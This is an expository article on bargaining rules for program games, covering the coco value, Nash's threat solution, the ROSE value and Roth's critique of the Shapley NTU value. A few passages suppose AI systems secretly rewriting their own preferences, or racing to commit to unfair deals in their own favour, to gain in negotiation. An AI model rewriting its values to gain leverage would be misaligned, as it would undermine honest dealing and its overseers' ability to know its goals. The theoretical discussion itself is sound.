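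The exchange rate could also be based on the range of payoffs. Stuart Armstrong, who often writes about bargaining on LessWrong, proposed the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution in *Gains from trade*. Like relative utilitarianism, it maximises a sum, but it defines a player's best payoff as whatever they could get by controlling everything, even at the other's expense. In his example, a slug-like creature with a single leaf bargains with a republic that has a galaxy's resources. The creature could gain a galaxy of leaves by controlling the republic, so dividing by its range makes each leaf count for almost nothing. The republic has little to gain from the creature, so its small gains count heavily. Armstrong accepts this result as a reflection of their relative power.

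Alice's best outcome is 3 units above her disagreement utility and Bob's is 6 above his, so two of Bob's units count as one of Alice's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule implies the same rate. But Armstrong's sum is largest at utilities of (3, 6), while equal gains at that rate give (3.4, 4.8). Players who agree on an exchange rate must therefore still agree whether to equalise the converted gains or maximise their sum.

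This difference matters even more when somebody adds an option that the players would never agree on. Suppose the programs could jointly produce an outcome worth 20 to Bob and −100 to Alice. Bob's best gain rises from 6 to 18, so each of his units counts for a third as much. The sum of converted gains is now largest at (5, 0), where Bob gets less than he would without a deal, so his author would refuse. If the players equalise the converted gains, they reach (2.7, 6.2), and the useless option has helped Bob. The option doesn't change the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, because Alice would never accept it.

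Variance is another way to set the scale. If each of the four cells in Alice and Bob's table counts once, the standard deviation is 1.80 for Alice and 3.16 for Bob, so the rate is about 1.75 and equal gains give (3.47, 4.58). But Bob could push the rate towards 3 and his payoff towards 5.5 by adding many copies of "defect" to his list of actions, identical except in name. If Alice did this with her own "defect", the outcome would move towards (3.91, 3.27). Using a probability for each outcome instead of a count of cells would prevent this, but the players would have to agree on the probabilities.

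*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* gives a reason to prefer some of these scales to others. The mutual worth scale corresponds to what a player would pay to move from the default to full control of the decision. Another scale corresponds to what a player would pay to take the decision away from an enemy and leave it to chance. Scaling by variance doesn't fit this interpretation. When there is no currency, the payments are hypothetical even for the scales that do fit.

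### Rates from outside the game

Irrelevant options and duplicate actions can't affect an exchange rate that the players fix before they know the game. In his earlier posts on splitting a cake, Armstrong recommended that players choose the weights on their utilities in advance, maximise the weighted sum in whatever game they face, and stick to the weights afterwards.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two games two players face, and they get nothing if they disagree. The frontier is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 3) in the first game and from (3, 0) to (0, 1) in the second. If the players gain equally in each game, each gets 0.75. Nash's rule gives them 0.5 and 1.5 in one game and the reverse in the other, for an average of 1 each. If they maximise the plain sum instead, player 2 takes 3 in the first game and player 1 takes 3 in the second, for an average of 1.5 each, twice what they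 get from equal gains.

After the toss, however, one player is due to receive nothing and would abandon the agreement for any better offer. The scheme works if the authors submit their programs before the toss and can't replace them. Equal weights look natural here only because the two games are mirror images. In general, to find the weights, the players have to bargain over the whole collection of possible games, and they need a fairness rule for that bargain too. One reader compared the proposal to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Armstrong's players know less than usual about the game, but they still know who they are and what they want, so each can argue for favourable weights.

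The remaining source is well-being. In the 2009 discussion of Slepnev's tangent rule, a forum user called conchis argued that comparing utilities is hard in practice but not impossible in principle. In conchis's view, a fairness rule should take into account whether one person gets much more than another, so it should depend on the units of utility.

Nesov replied that rescaling leaves preferences unchanged. If you cooperate with an agent purely to achieve your own goals, he argued, you care only about how it behaves. The scale on which it stores its preferences doesn't affect its behaviour, so it can't affect which deal you should make. Conchis agreed, but took this as a sign that the discussion wasn't really about fairness.

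Nesov was largely talking about preferences, and conchis about well-being. A measure of well-being would easily pass the test of irrelevant options, since an unused option doesn't change how much anyone benefits from the others. But a self-interested author has no reason to accept a smaller payoff because the other side needs more, unless refusing would lose them the deal. Well-being may also be impossible to measure for some players. When Wei Dai asked how to compare the well-being of AI systems that can modify themselves, conchis had no suggestion and wasn't sure whether their well-being mattered.

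### Players who misstate their utilities

All of this assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. If they have to report them, they can also lie about the exchange rate. Under equal gains, Bob can get 6 instead of 3.75 by claiming that four of his units are worth only one of Alice's. His choices can't expose this claim as false, because his preferences are the same in any unit. Kıbrıs gives a similar example of a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country. Doubling the Union's utility numbers moves the equal-gains tariff from 1/2 to 2/3, which is worse for the Union. Each side therefore does best to claim that it benefits little, whereas it would do best to exaggerate its benefit if the players maximized the sum of utilities.

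A rule that ignores units can still reward lies, however. In *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, Armstrong uses two games to prove that any efficient and symmetric procedure will sometimes reward a liar.

1. In the first game, the possible outcomes are (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). If both players are honest, an efficient and symmetric procedure has to choose (0.95, 0.95).
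2. Player 2 falsely claims that this outcome is worth only 0.4. The reported frontier now runs from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.4) and on to (1, 0). Any point on the first stretch, apart from its lower end, is really a lottery between (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.95), which gives player 2 more than 0.95. So if lying never pays, the procedure must choose a point on the second stretch.
3. In the second game, the outcomes are (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Honest players get (0.55, 0.55). But player 1 claims that (0.4, 0.6) is really (0.6, 0.6), and that (0.6, 0.4) is really (0.95, 0.4).
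4. The reports now describe exactly the same problem as in step 2, so the procedure must again choose on the second stretch. In truth, that stretch runs from (0.6, 0.4) to (1, 0). Player 1 gets at least 0.6 by lying, instead of 0.55.

One commenter objected that a lie makes the situation asymmetric and should be part of the decision problem. Another replied that the procedure can use only the reported utilities, so it is reasonable to require symmetric results from symmetric reports. The condition that nobody gains by being the only one to lie is then the usual condition for an equilibrium. Armstrong accepted that the liar has to know the available outcomes and the other player's utilities.

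Under equal gains, the first lie raises player 2's true payoff only from 0.95 to 0.97. But *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that lies can do far more damage. Under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and mutual worth rules, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any single outcome that both players prefer to disagreement. The basic method is to claim to prefer no deal to every other acceptable outcome. An external authority that sets the disagreement point can't prevent this. If both players try it, they usually end up with no deal. One commenter on Armstrong's piece concluded that an agent has no influence over which mutually beneficial deal it gets unless it is willing to refuse some of them.

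The first remedy Armstrong discusses in *Lying in negotiations* is a procedure that makes honesty safe, such as tossing a coin to decide who chooses the outcome. A player who might win the toss has no reason to misstate a preference. For Alice and Bob, the toss yields (5, 0) or (0, 8) with equal probability, an average of (2.5, 4). Mutual cooperation would give both of them more. Armstrong suspects that all safe procedures are variations on this one and that they give up most of the benefit of trading.

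Players can also hide their own utilities, since a liar needs to know what the other side will accept. Or they can deal with many partners at once, so that no single lie works against all of them. A remedy better suited to programs is to inspect the other side's code and refuse to trade with anyone whose real preferences are hard to discover. But in a program game, the code shows what a program will do, not what its author wants, so Bob's author can write a readable program that contains false payoffs.

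Inspection works better if the program is itself the player and its code contains its actual preferences. But the player might still change those preferences before it is inspected. Suppose Bob is an AI system that values the four outcomes in the table at 0, 2, 6 and 8. It changes the last two values to 3 and 4. These are now its real preferences, so an inspector finds no lie. Equalizing gains now leads to mutual cooperation, where Alice and the new Bob each gain 1. By its old values, Bob receives 6 instead of 3.75.

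A participant in the 2009 discussion raised this problem for the tangent rule. Slepnev didn't think it was a serious objection, because players in many games can benefit by limiting themselves, as Thomas Schelling had described in *The Strategy of Conflict*. The participant then suggested a new rule, which works out how each player would want to rewrite its utilities under the old rule and applies the old rule to those rewritten utilities. Players then have no reason to rewrite their utilities themselves. The new rule might lack some of the old rule's attractive properties, but the old rule didn't really have those properties when players could modify themselves.

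The fix works only if the rewriting stops somewhere, as it can under Nash's rule. When two players divide a single good, Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, notes that each does best to report the least risk-averse utility function available, whatever the other reports. According to Kıbrıs, they then divide the good equally. Under equal gains with freely chosen units, the rewriting has no stopping point, because Bob and Alice can each always do a little better by shrinking their numbers further. If each may shrink them by a factor of ten at most, both will do so, the changes will cancel out, and they will be back at (3.75, 3.75). The programs' authors could avoid this contest by writing a fixed exchange rate into both programs, but Alice's author would want a rate of 1 or lower and Bob's author would want 4 or higher.

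## Two hot-dog sellers with and without side payments

Traders who can pay each other in dollars have a natural exchange rate between their utilities, which Alice and Bob lacked. Kalai and Kalai show what difference this makes with an example of two hot-dog sellers. Every day, each seller chooses between the airport, which has 80 customers, and the beach, which has 200. Seller 1 makes $3 per customer and seller 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

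| | Seller 2 at the airport | Seller 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Seller 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each seller earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most together, $680, if seller 2 went to the airport. But seller 2 would then make only $80, so seller 1 has to offer something in return, either money or some days when seller 2 has the beach alone.

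How much seller 2 can ask for depends on what happens if the talks fail. In the earlier examples, that outcome was mostly fixed in advance. Here each seller chooses what to do if the talks fail, and can make that choice with the negotiation in mind.

### Splitting the game in two

Suppose first that the sellers can pay each other. Any two payoffs equal their average, plus half the difference for one player and minus half the difference for the other. Kalai and Kalai write every cell of the table this way:

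| | Seller 2 at the airport | Seller 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 at the airport** | 80 + 40, 80 − 40 | 220 + 20, 220 − 20 |
| **Seller 1 at the beach** | 340 + 260, 340 − 260 | 200 + 100, 200 − 100 |

The averages form a team game, in which both sellers want the same thing and can get at most 340 each. The half-differences form a zero-sum game, in which whatever one seller wins the other loses. In that game, seller 1 does best at the beach, and seller 2 then goes there too, to lose 100 instead of 260. Adding the two results gives 340 + 100 = 440 for seller 1 and 340 − 100 = 240 for seller 2. Kalai and Kalai call this pair of payoffs the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. To reach it, seller 1 sells alone at the beach, earns $600 and pays seller 2 $160.

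The zero-sum game only measures how well each seller would do against the other in a fight, and the sellers never play it. We get the same answer by starting from (300, 100) and dividing the extra $280 equally.

Sometimes the players disagree about who would win the fight. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two wrestlers competing for a $1,000 prize. They would share a $500 bonus for a good show, but they can put one on only if they choreograph the match. If each expects to win a real fight, they can hold one in private, choreograph the public match, and arrange payments so that the private winner ends up with $1,250 and the loser with $250. Two programs could presumably simulate the fight instead.

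### The conditions behind the coco value

In two-player games with money, the coco value is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The players' shares add up to the largest total they can earn.
- **Payoff dominance.** If one player's payoff is larger than the other's in every cell, that player's share is larger too.
- **Shift invariance.** Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's share.
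- **Redundant actions.** A new action that is equivalent to a mixture of old ones changes nothing.
- **Monotonicity in actions.** A player who gains an action doesn't end up with less.

The argument is easy to follow with the sellers' numbers. We show that seller 1 must get at least 440.

1. Subtract 440 from all of seller 1's payoffs and 240 from all of seller 2's. By shift invariance, it is enough to show that seller 1 now gets at least 0.
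2. Give seller 2 a new action that yields (0, 0) whatever seller 1 does. By monotonicity, this can't hurt seller 2. The largest total is still 0, so it can't help seller 1.
3. Take away seller 1's option of going to the airport. By monotonicity, this can't help seller 1 either.
4. The outcomes that remain are (160, −160), (−140, −140) and (0, 0). Seller 1 never gets less than seller 2, so by payoff dominance seller 1's share is at least as large. (A tiny shift in seller 1's favour takes care of the ties.) The shares add up to 0, so seller 1 gets at least 0.

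Steps 2 and 3 could only lower seller 1's share, so it was at least $440 before them too. By the same reasoning, seller 2 gets at least $240, and the two amounts add up to the full $680. The condition on redundant actions matters only when a player's best strategy in the zero-sum game is mixed.

The argument here depends mostly on monotonicity, which Kalai and Kalai defend with the example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get 0. The coco value is 3 each, so whoever waters receives a payment of 2. Now suppose one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. The other would rather water without payment than let the lawn die. If the neighbour with the broken sprinkler could therefore refuse to pay and keep the 5, each neighbour would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The coco value avoids this because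 it still gives both neighbours 3.

The same numbers could describe two neighbours, one of whom owns a lawn that the other enjoys looking at. Kalai and Kalai accept that it may then be unfair for the owner to demand payment for watering it. The payoff table doesn't show who owns the lawn, so no rule based on the table alone can treat the two cases differently.

### The value needs a common currency

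The coco value adds and subtracts the two players' payoffs, so it depends on the units of those payoffs. If we triple seller 2's numbers without changing any preferences, the coco value becomes (420, 420), which is (420, 140) in the original units. Money removes this ambiguity only if utility is transferable, and the players must also be able to make binding agreements about payments.

At the tripled rate, the two efficient arrangements have the same total, 840. The sellers can therefore reach (420, 140) without payments by tossing a fair coin each day to decide who gets the beach. Kalai and Kalai warn that extending the coco value to games without transfers would mean choosing between incompatible axioms, because Nash, Raiffa and others based their solutions for such games on different bargaining rules.

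### Choosing what to do if talks fail

Suppose now that the sellers can't pay each other. Their frontier is the straight line from (240, 200) to (600, 80), and they can move along it by changing how often each has the beach alone. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to situations like this, in which threats can play a role. Each player first commits to a threat, the action they will take if the talks fail. The outcome of the two threats becomes the disagreement point, and the players then apply Nash's original rule. Each pair of threats leads to the following deal:

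| | Seller 2 threatens the airport | Seller 2 threatens the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 threatens the airport** | 420, 140 | 240, 200 |
| **Seller 1 threatens the beach** | 600, 80 | 420, 140 |

Each seller gets a better deal by threatening to go to the beach, whatever the other threatens. The result is (420, 140), the same payoffs as the fair coin. They match because seller 1 gives up $3 on the frontier for every $1 that seller 2 gains, so Nash's rule favours seller 1 more when seller 1's threat payoff is large compared with three times seller 2's. The threat game is therefore the coco value's zero-sum game with the frontier's exchange rate.

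If the sellers split the gains equally instead, both still threaten to go to the beach, and each gains $60. The payoffs are then (360, 160), with seller 1 at the beach one day in three. Splitting the gains equally means weighting each seller's dollars the same even though they can't exchange any, so seller 1 gives up a lot of profit to raise seller 2's a little.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* explains that Nash also derived the threat solution from axioms. He added two conditions to a version of his earlier axioms. The first is that restricting a player's possible threats can't help that player. The second is that there is some way to restrict both players to a single threat each without helping player 1. In the sellers' case, each player's single threat is to go to the beach.

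Nash assumed that the players could enforce their agreement. Their threats must also be binding, because a player whose threat has failed may not want to carry it out. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), Abreu and Pearce consider this a much smaller problem in repeated games with contracts, where they find a similar basis for Nash's solution. Their earlier paper, *Bargaining, Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games* (2007), shows that a player can guarantee almost all of their share under Nash's threat solution by imitating an obstinate player, who asks for exactly that share in every period, accepts nothing less, and carries out Nash's threat while waiting. Seller 1 would go to the beach every day until seller 2 agreed to the coin.

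This result is stronger than a folk theorem because it favours one point on the frontier. But it relies on waiting that leaves the other player worse off. In a program game played once, nobody has to wait, although the code does solve Nash's problem of making threats binding.

### Paying someone not to burn

The sellers' threats are believable because each would go to the beach anyway. In a harder case, only player 2 has a choice. Player 2 can do nothing, which gives payoffs of (10, 0), or burn some of player 1's property, which gives (4, −1). Burning hurts both players, so without commitments player 2 never does it.

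If the players can make payments, the coco value is (7.5, 2.5). The largest total is 10, so the team game gives each player 5. In the zero-sum game, player 2 burns, because that cuts player 1's lead from 10 to 5. The coco value adds half of the remaining lead, 2.5, to player 1's share and subtracts it from player 2's. Player 1 therefore pays player 2 $2.50 not to burn, and ends up with less than the $10 it would get in the ordinary equilibrium. Nash's threat solution can also leave a player worse off than an equilibrium without any agreement.

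Player 2 can enforce the payment with a program that burns unless the other program pays $2.50. Player 1 then gets $7.50 by paying and $4 by refusing. But the same kind of program could enforce any payment up to $6, and it is also an equilibrium for player 1's program never to pay and player 2's never to burn. The coco value selects one of these payments.

Slepnev's program, Freaky Fairness, gives each player their security value, $4 for player 1 and $0 for player 2, and divides the remaining $6 equally. Player 2 therefore gets $3, which is 50 cents more than the coco value because Freaky Fairness ignores what burning costs player 2. If that cost rose from $1 to $3, player 2's coco value would fall to $1.50, and at $6 or more it would be zero, while player 2 would still get $3 under Freaky Fairness.

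Kalai and Kalai prefer to count the harm a threat would do to the person making it, since a threat that hurts that person more than the victim isn't credible. Programs can make even such a threat credible, but if there is any chance that they will fail to match, the programmers have to take that harm seriously.

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) extends this calculation to any number of players who can make payments, and uses it to estimate what a "spoiler" could extract. If a large number of people can produce something only with a regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth 25% of the total output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42%, but only 8.5% if either one's approval is enough. Punishing regulators who refuse without good reason lowers these figures. If a single regulator expects a punishment equal to half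 of the lost output, the position is worth only about 6%.

Kohlberg and Neyman present these numbers as a measure of how tempting it is to demand bribes. Kalai and Kalai recommend the same kind of calculation to arbitrators who want a fair outcome. The calculation measures bargaining power well enough, but it doesn't show whether anyone ought to get 25% for withholding a signature.

Without payments, the threat to burn is useless because player 1 has nothing to offer player 2. The players can reach only (10, 0), (4, −1) and lotteries between them. Both prefer (10, 0) to all the others, so any efficient rule selects it.

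Some threats still work without side payments, because the sellers can bargain over days at the beach. Suppose that whenever both are at the beach, seller 2 can scare off half of seller 1's customers at a cost of $20. If the talks fail, they now get (150, 80) instead of (300, 100). Nash's threat solution moves to (375, 155), and seller 1 has the beach on three days in eight instead of four.

A bargaining rule that rewards threats gives players a reason to prepare them. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study players who can spend resources on "guns" before they bargain. Guns improve their owner's position if the players reach no deal, but leave less for them to share. The choice of bargaining rule can affect how much the players waste on guns, so norms against threats can matter even if the guns are never used.

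### The first program to prove its code

In the burning game, each player wants the other to treat their program as fixed. Player 2 does best to burn nothing if player 1 has already committed never to pay, but player 1 does best to pay if player 2 has already committed to burn unless paid.

Wei Dai applied this to AI systems that can show each other their source code. Suppose one system can prove what its code is to another that can't credibly deny having received the proof. It should then rewrite its code to insist on an unfair deal in its own favour, and prove that it has done so. If it does this before the other system does, the other can only accept or do worse. Dai concluded that the success of Freaky Fairness seems to depend on how the proofs are exchanged.

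He was responding to Thomas Schelling's example of two people who parachute into unknown mountains and have to find each other. One has a radio that can transmit but not receive. That person announces a position and waits there, so the other has to do all the climbing. Being unable to listen is an advantage here, and it would be worth breaking the radio's receiver on purpose.

Even without side payments, each seller can gain a lot by committing first. Each can guarantee what they earn when both are at the beach, which is $300 for seller 1 and $100 for seller 2. If seller 1 commits first, seller 1 can demand the beach almost five days in six, and then averages nearly $540 while seller 2 averages just over $100. If seller 2 commits first, seller 2 can demand almost the same share of days, and then averages nearly $180 while seller 1 averages just over $300. If both make these demands at once,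 they earn only the guaranteed amounts.

Players in an ordinary program game submit their programs simultaneously, but a player may still be able to commit earlier, for example by publishing their code and giving up the ability to change it. The same problem arises in Kalai and Kalai's lawn example if the neighbour who can water leaves after irrevocably ordering the gardener to water only if the other neighbour pays $4. The neighbour who can water then gets 5 and the other gets 1, which reverses the advantage of the broken sprinkler. Kalai and Kalai see the coco value as a way to balance such contradictory commitments.

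One reply to Dai was that the second system is forced to accept only if it treats the first system's code as fixed, as the maximiser did when it gave in to a program that always asked for $9. Two selfish systems that both reason this way and can both commit will generally sabotage each other. A system that refuses unfair deals gives the other no reason to rush, but its author again has to decide which deals it should refuse.

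### Diffractor's attempt to reward threats less

The coco value gives players a reason to find new ways to hurt each other. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the LessWrong user Diffractor (2022) points out that a player who gains a costless option that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor traces the problem to monotonicity in actions. In step 3 of the proof, seller 1 loses every option except the most effective threat. You might well pay someone who was stuck with a harmful action through no fault of their own, but it doesn't follow that you should pay the same amount to someone who chose that action when they had other options.

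Diffractor's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, the other driver has to swerve. Adding a steering wheel to that car makes its driver worse off, because the other driver can now demand that they take turns swerving.

Diffractor first suggested that each player's action after failed talks should be a best response to the other's. The players would then split any gain over that outcome equally. This doesn't change the coco value for the hot-dog sellers, who would both go to the beach anyway. In the burning game, player 2 would leave things alone and get nothing.

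But many games have several outcomes in which everyone is making a best response, and the proposal has no rule for choosing among them. Small changes to the game can also change the result greatly. If burning gave player 2 one cent instead of −1, it would become the best response, and player 2's share would jump from nothing to about $3.

One commenter also doubted that the coco value's threats are unrealistic, since players are free to choose any policy. A driver in Chicken can choose to go straight if the talks fail, and may do better for having chosen that policy. Another commenter suggested using whatever would actually happen if talks failed, although that is hard to know if the players always reach agreement.

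Later in 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". In a two-player game with money, it works like this:

1. A coin toss gives one player the initiative.
2. That player commits to a move, on the assumption that the other will simply choose the reply that earns them the most. The first player can pay the other just enough to choose a different reply that is better for the pair.
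3. The second player proposes the best joint outcome of the whole game instead. The first player gets exactly what step 2 would have given them, and the second keeps the rest.
4. Each player's share is the average over the two results of the coin toss.

If seller 1 has the initiative, seller 1 commits to the beach. Seller 2 could earn $100 by going there too, so seller 1 pays seller 2 $20 to go to the airport, where seller 2 earns $80. Seller 1 ends up with $580 and seller 2 with $100, and no joint outcome is better. If seller 2 has the initiative, seller 2 commits to the beach and pays seller 1 $60 to go to the airport, which leaves seller 2 with $140. Seller 1 then proposes that they swap places, with seller 2 still getting $140 and seller 1 keeping $540. Averaging the two cases gives seller 1 $560 and seller 2 $120, so seller 1 pays seller 2 $40, compared with $160 under the coco value.

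Let T be the largest total the players can earn, and let E₁ and E₂ be the amounts players 1 and 2 can each secure in step 2 when they have the initiative. Player 1's share is then (T + E₁ − E₂)/2, which for seller 1 is (680 + 580 − 140)/2 = 560. The coco value has the same form, but uses the difference between the players' payoffs in a fight instead of E₁ − E₂.

A threat to destroy a fixed amount of the other player's money doesn't affect the ROSE value. It lowers what the victim could earn alone and the total by the same amount, so the threatener can't extract more. In the burning game, player 2 gets nothing. When one player can act and the other can only pay, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only efficient rule under which neither player gets less than they can guarantee, duplicate actions don't matter, the player who acts never loses by having more options, and costless threats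 to destroy the other player's money change nothing. Diffractor had no equally satisfying proof for games in which both players can act.

With more players, the value is an average over every order of initiative. A simpler version based on coalitions fails in Diffractor's example, where several housemates share their home with a bomb that counts as a player. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, unless somebody puts a dollar in it. No coalition wants to be responsible for that dollar, so the simpler version gives the bomb a share close to −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by exploding.

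### Objections to the ROSE value

The ROSE value is harsh on seller 2, who gets only $20 of the extra $280 that an agreement earns the sellers. Nobody has threatened anyone, since the beach is simply where seller 2 earns the most. One reader made a similar complaint about a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, the customer pays one cent. The reader suggested that the baker make the deal before baking, when the ingredients still count as a cost.

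The ROSE value also has the broken sprinkler problem. While both neighbours can water, they get 3 each by symmetry. If one sprinkler breaks, its owner gets 5 and the neighbour who can still water gets only 1, which they could have had alone. So the ROSE value gives people a reason to reduce their own abilities, even though it removes a reason to build weapons.

It also doesn't stop threats that depend on what the victim does. Suppose seller 2 can destroy seller 1's takings at no cost, but only when both are at the beach. With the initiative, seller 2 can now go to the beach, and seller 1 will choose the airport without being paid to. Seller 2's share rises from $120 to $150. Under the coco value it would rise from $240 to $320. Diffractor accepts that such threats still benefit the threatener, but argues that the reward depends on how much the threatener gains from them rather than on how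 much they would hurt the victim. Some readers weren't sure that a rule should resist all such threats. If an action really would make you $10 better off, they argued, it's reasonable for someone to pay you $10 not to take it.

Without money, the rule takes its exchange rate from the slope of the frontier, as the Nash threat solution does. For a bargaining problem with a disagreement point, we can find the answer by drawing two lines. The vertical line is at the most player 1 could get without making player 2 worse off than no deal, and the horizontal line is at the most player 2 could get without making player 1 worse off than no deal. A frontier point is a ROSE point if it is the midpoint of a tangent segment between these two lines.

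The hot-dog sellers' frontier is straight, so their only ROSE point is (420, 140), the same as Nash's threat solution. If Alice and Bob fall back on mutual defection in their unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, their ROSE point is about (3.56, 4.33), which is better for Alice than the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

The disagreement point affects the ROSE points only by limiting what each player can ask for. In Kalai and Smorodinsky's first problem, the frontier runs from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). If failed talks gave player 2 a payoff of −100 instead of 0, Nash's solution would move from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). The ROSE points wouldn't move, because player 1 still couldn't get more than 1.

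This problem has three ROSE points: (0.5, 0.83), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.83, 0.5). The construction doesn't single out any of them, so two programs that both follow it could still aim for different outcomes.

Diffractor's tentative remedy is to bargain again over which point to use, with a better fallback each time. For example, the players could agree to toss a coin between the two outer points if the next round fails, which guarantees each of them 0.67. The new problem again has three ROSE points, but each player's best and worst are only about 0.04 apart, down from 0.33.

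The gap never closes completely, and one commenter objected that an obstinate player could threaten to destroy everything over the remaining gap. Diffractor replied that a player can't prevent the other side from being obstinate and can only try to make sure the other side doesn't benefit from it, even when the two have slightly different ideas of what counts as obstinate.

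## Roth's three-player game and the rival values for games without transfers

In 2010, before benelliott found the flaw in Freaky Fairness, Slepnev thought programs could share their gains fairly and punish defectors in two kinds of games. In symmetric games, the players could aim for the best outcome that treats them all alike, and in games with money they could use the Shapley value. He considered every other game an open problem.

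Another LessWrong user, Perplexed, asked what was wrong with Nash's bargaining solution with threats. Slepnev didn't see where its disagreement point would come from in a game with several equilibria. Perplexed referred him to Nash's 1953 paper, where the players' threats determine that point, and Slepnev conceded that he had missed it.

Nash's paper covers only two players, though. Perplexed recalled that textbooks extend the Shapley value to games without transfers, but Slepnev had the impression that there were many competing values, each with its own axioms and none generally accepted. With three players, a rule must account for what each pair could do without the third, and without money no single number measures that. Perplexed agreed that coalitions complicate matters, and saw no real justification for the usual convention of weighting them all equally.

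### Imaginary payments

Shapley extended his own value to games without transfers in 1969. His method borrows the answer from a game with money:

1. Give each player a weight, and multiply that player's payoffs by it.
2. Pretend that the players can transfer these weighted payoffs one for one. The strength of a coalition is then a single number, the largest weighted total that its members can secure.
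3. Compute the Shapley value of this imaginary game, and divide each player's share by their weight to get back to the original units.
4. If the players can reach the result without any transfers, keep it. Otherwise, try other weights.

In Alice and Bob's unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, equal weights lead to 4.5 each, which is what they would get with money. These weights fail step 4 because, without transfers, Bob can get at most 1.5 if Alice gets 4.5.

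Now let Alice's units count three times as much as Bob's. The largest weighted total is 15, and every point on the edge from (3, 6) to (5, 0) reaches it. Alice can secure 6 in weighted units and Bob 2, which leaves 7 to share. Splitting this equally gives Alice 9.5, or 3.17 in her own units, and Bob 5.5. They can reach this point without transfers, so the method keeps it, and it is the Nash solution. The method gives the Nash solution in every two-player bargaining problem, because the weights that pass step 4 are the ones that match the slope of the frontier at Nash's outcome.

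### A game where two players want each other

*Values for Games without Sidepayments* (Roth, 1980) gives examples in which Shapley's method produces outcomes that rational players seem unlikely to reach. One example has three players, and we can turn it into a program game by letting each program name a partner. Two players who name each other form a pair, and everyone else gets nothing.

| Pair that forms | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
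|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In Roth's general version, player 3's partner gets p and player 3 gets 1 − p, where p is any number below 1/2. The table uses p = 1/4.

Players 1 and 2 each like the first row best and can bring it about without player 3, so they seem to have nothing to negotiate.

Shapley's method nevertheless gives each player 1/3. With equal weights, every pair can secure a total of 1, as can the whole group. The imaginary game is therefore the same as the three-player vote for a prize, where the Shapley value is an equal split. The players can reach that split without transfers through a lottery that picks players 1 and 2 with probability 5/9 and each of the other pairs with probability 2/9. No other positive weights give a split that the players can reach without transfers. If player 3's units counted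 for less, for instance, the first row alone would have the largest total, and it gives player 3 nothing. But the Shapley value would still give player 3 something, because player 3 adds to what player 1 or player 2 can secure alone.

In the vote, the player left out can always draw one of the others away with a better offer, but in Roth's game player 3 can never offer a partner more than 1/4. The imaginary payments remove this difference from the calculation, because they let player 3 pass on part of the 3/4. Step 4 checks whether the group can reach the final division without transfers, but no step checks this for the offers within pairs that went into the calculation.

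As in the vote, a copy check could enforce the equal split against any one player but not against a pair. Players 1 and 2 could raise their payoffs from 1/3 to 1/2 by both switching to programs that name each other. Unlike the vote, this game has a safe outcome, because its core contains the first row and no other outcome.

### Would player 1 take a bird in the hand?

Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-transferable Utility Value*, defended the equal split as a reasonable expectation when nobody knows which pair will form. Suppose player 3 reaches player 1 first and proposes a partnership. If player 1 refuses, player 3 will go to player 2, and if player 2 accepts, player 1 ends up with nothing. Player 1 might prefer a guaranteed 1/4 to that risk.

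How plausible Aumann's story is should depend on p. If player 1 thinks player 2 would accept with probability q, refusing is worth (1 − q)/2 on average, so accepting is better only when q is above 1 − 2p. That threshold is 50% at p = 1/4, 10% at p = 0.45 and 90% at p = 0.05. The story is therefore quite plausible at p = 0.45 and very strained at p = 0.05. Yet the Shapley NTU value, as economists call the result of Shapley's method, is a third for each player in all three cases.

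Roth stood by his criticism in a reply the following year. The best answer on his side is that nothing would start the fear, because players 1 and 2 each have no reason to accept player 3's offer except a suspicion that the other would have accepted it. A short conversation between them would remove that suspicion. Programs that read each other's source code don't even need the conversation. If each of the first two programs names the other whenever it can prove that the other will name it back, then by the argument from Löb's theorem they name each other, whatever player 3 offers.

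This answer assumes that the programmers of players 1 and 2 both thought of aiming for the first row. If they chose their targets without talking, player 1's programmer might worry about what player 2's programmer chose, and Aumann's argument regains some force. But the argument then supports an expected result that varies with p, which Shapley's method doesn't give.

In *Comments on Roth's Paper*, published in the same issue of *Econometrica*, Harsanyi (1980) argued that rules of this kind often run into similar difficulties. He thought the best way to avoid them was to model the bargaining move by move.

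### Harsanyi's dividends

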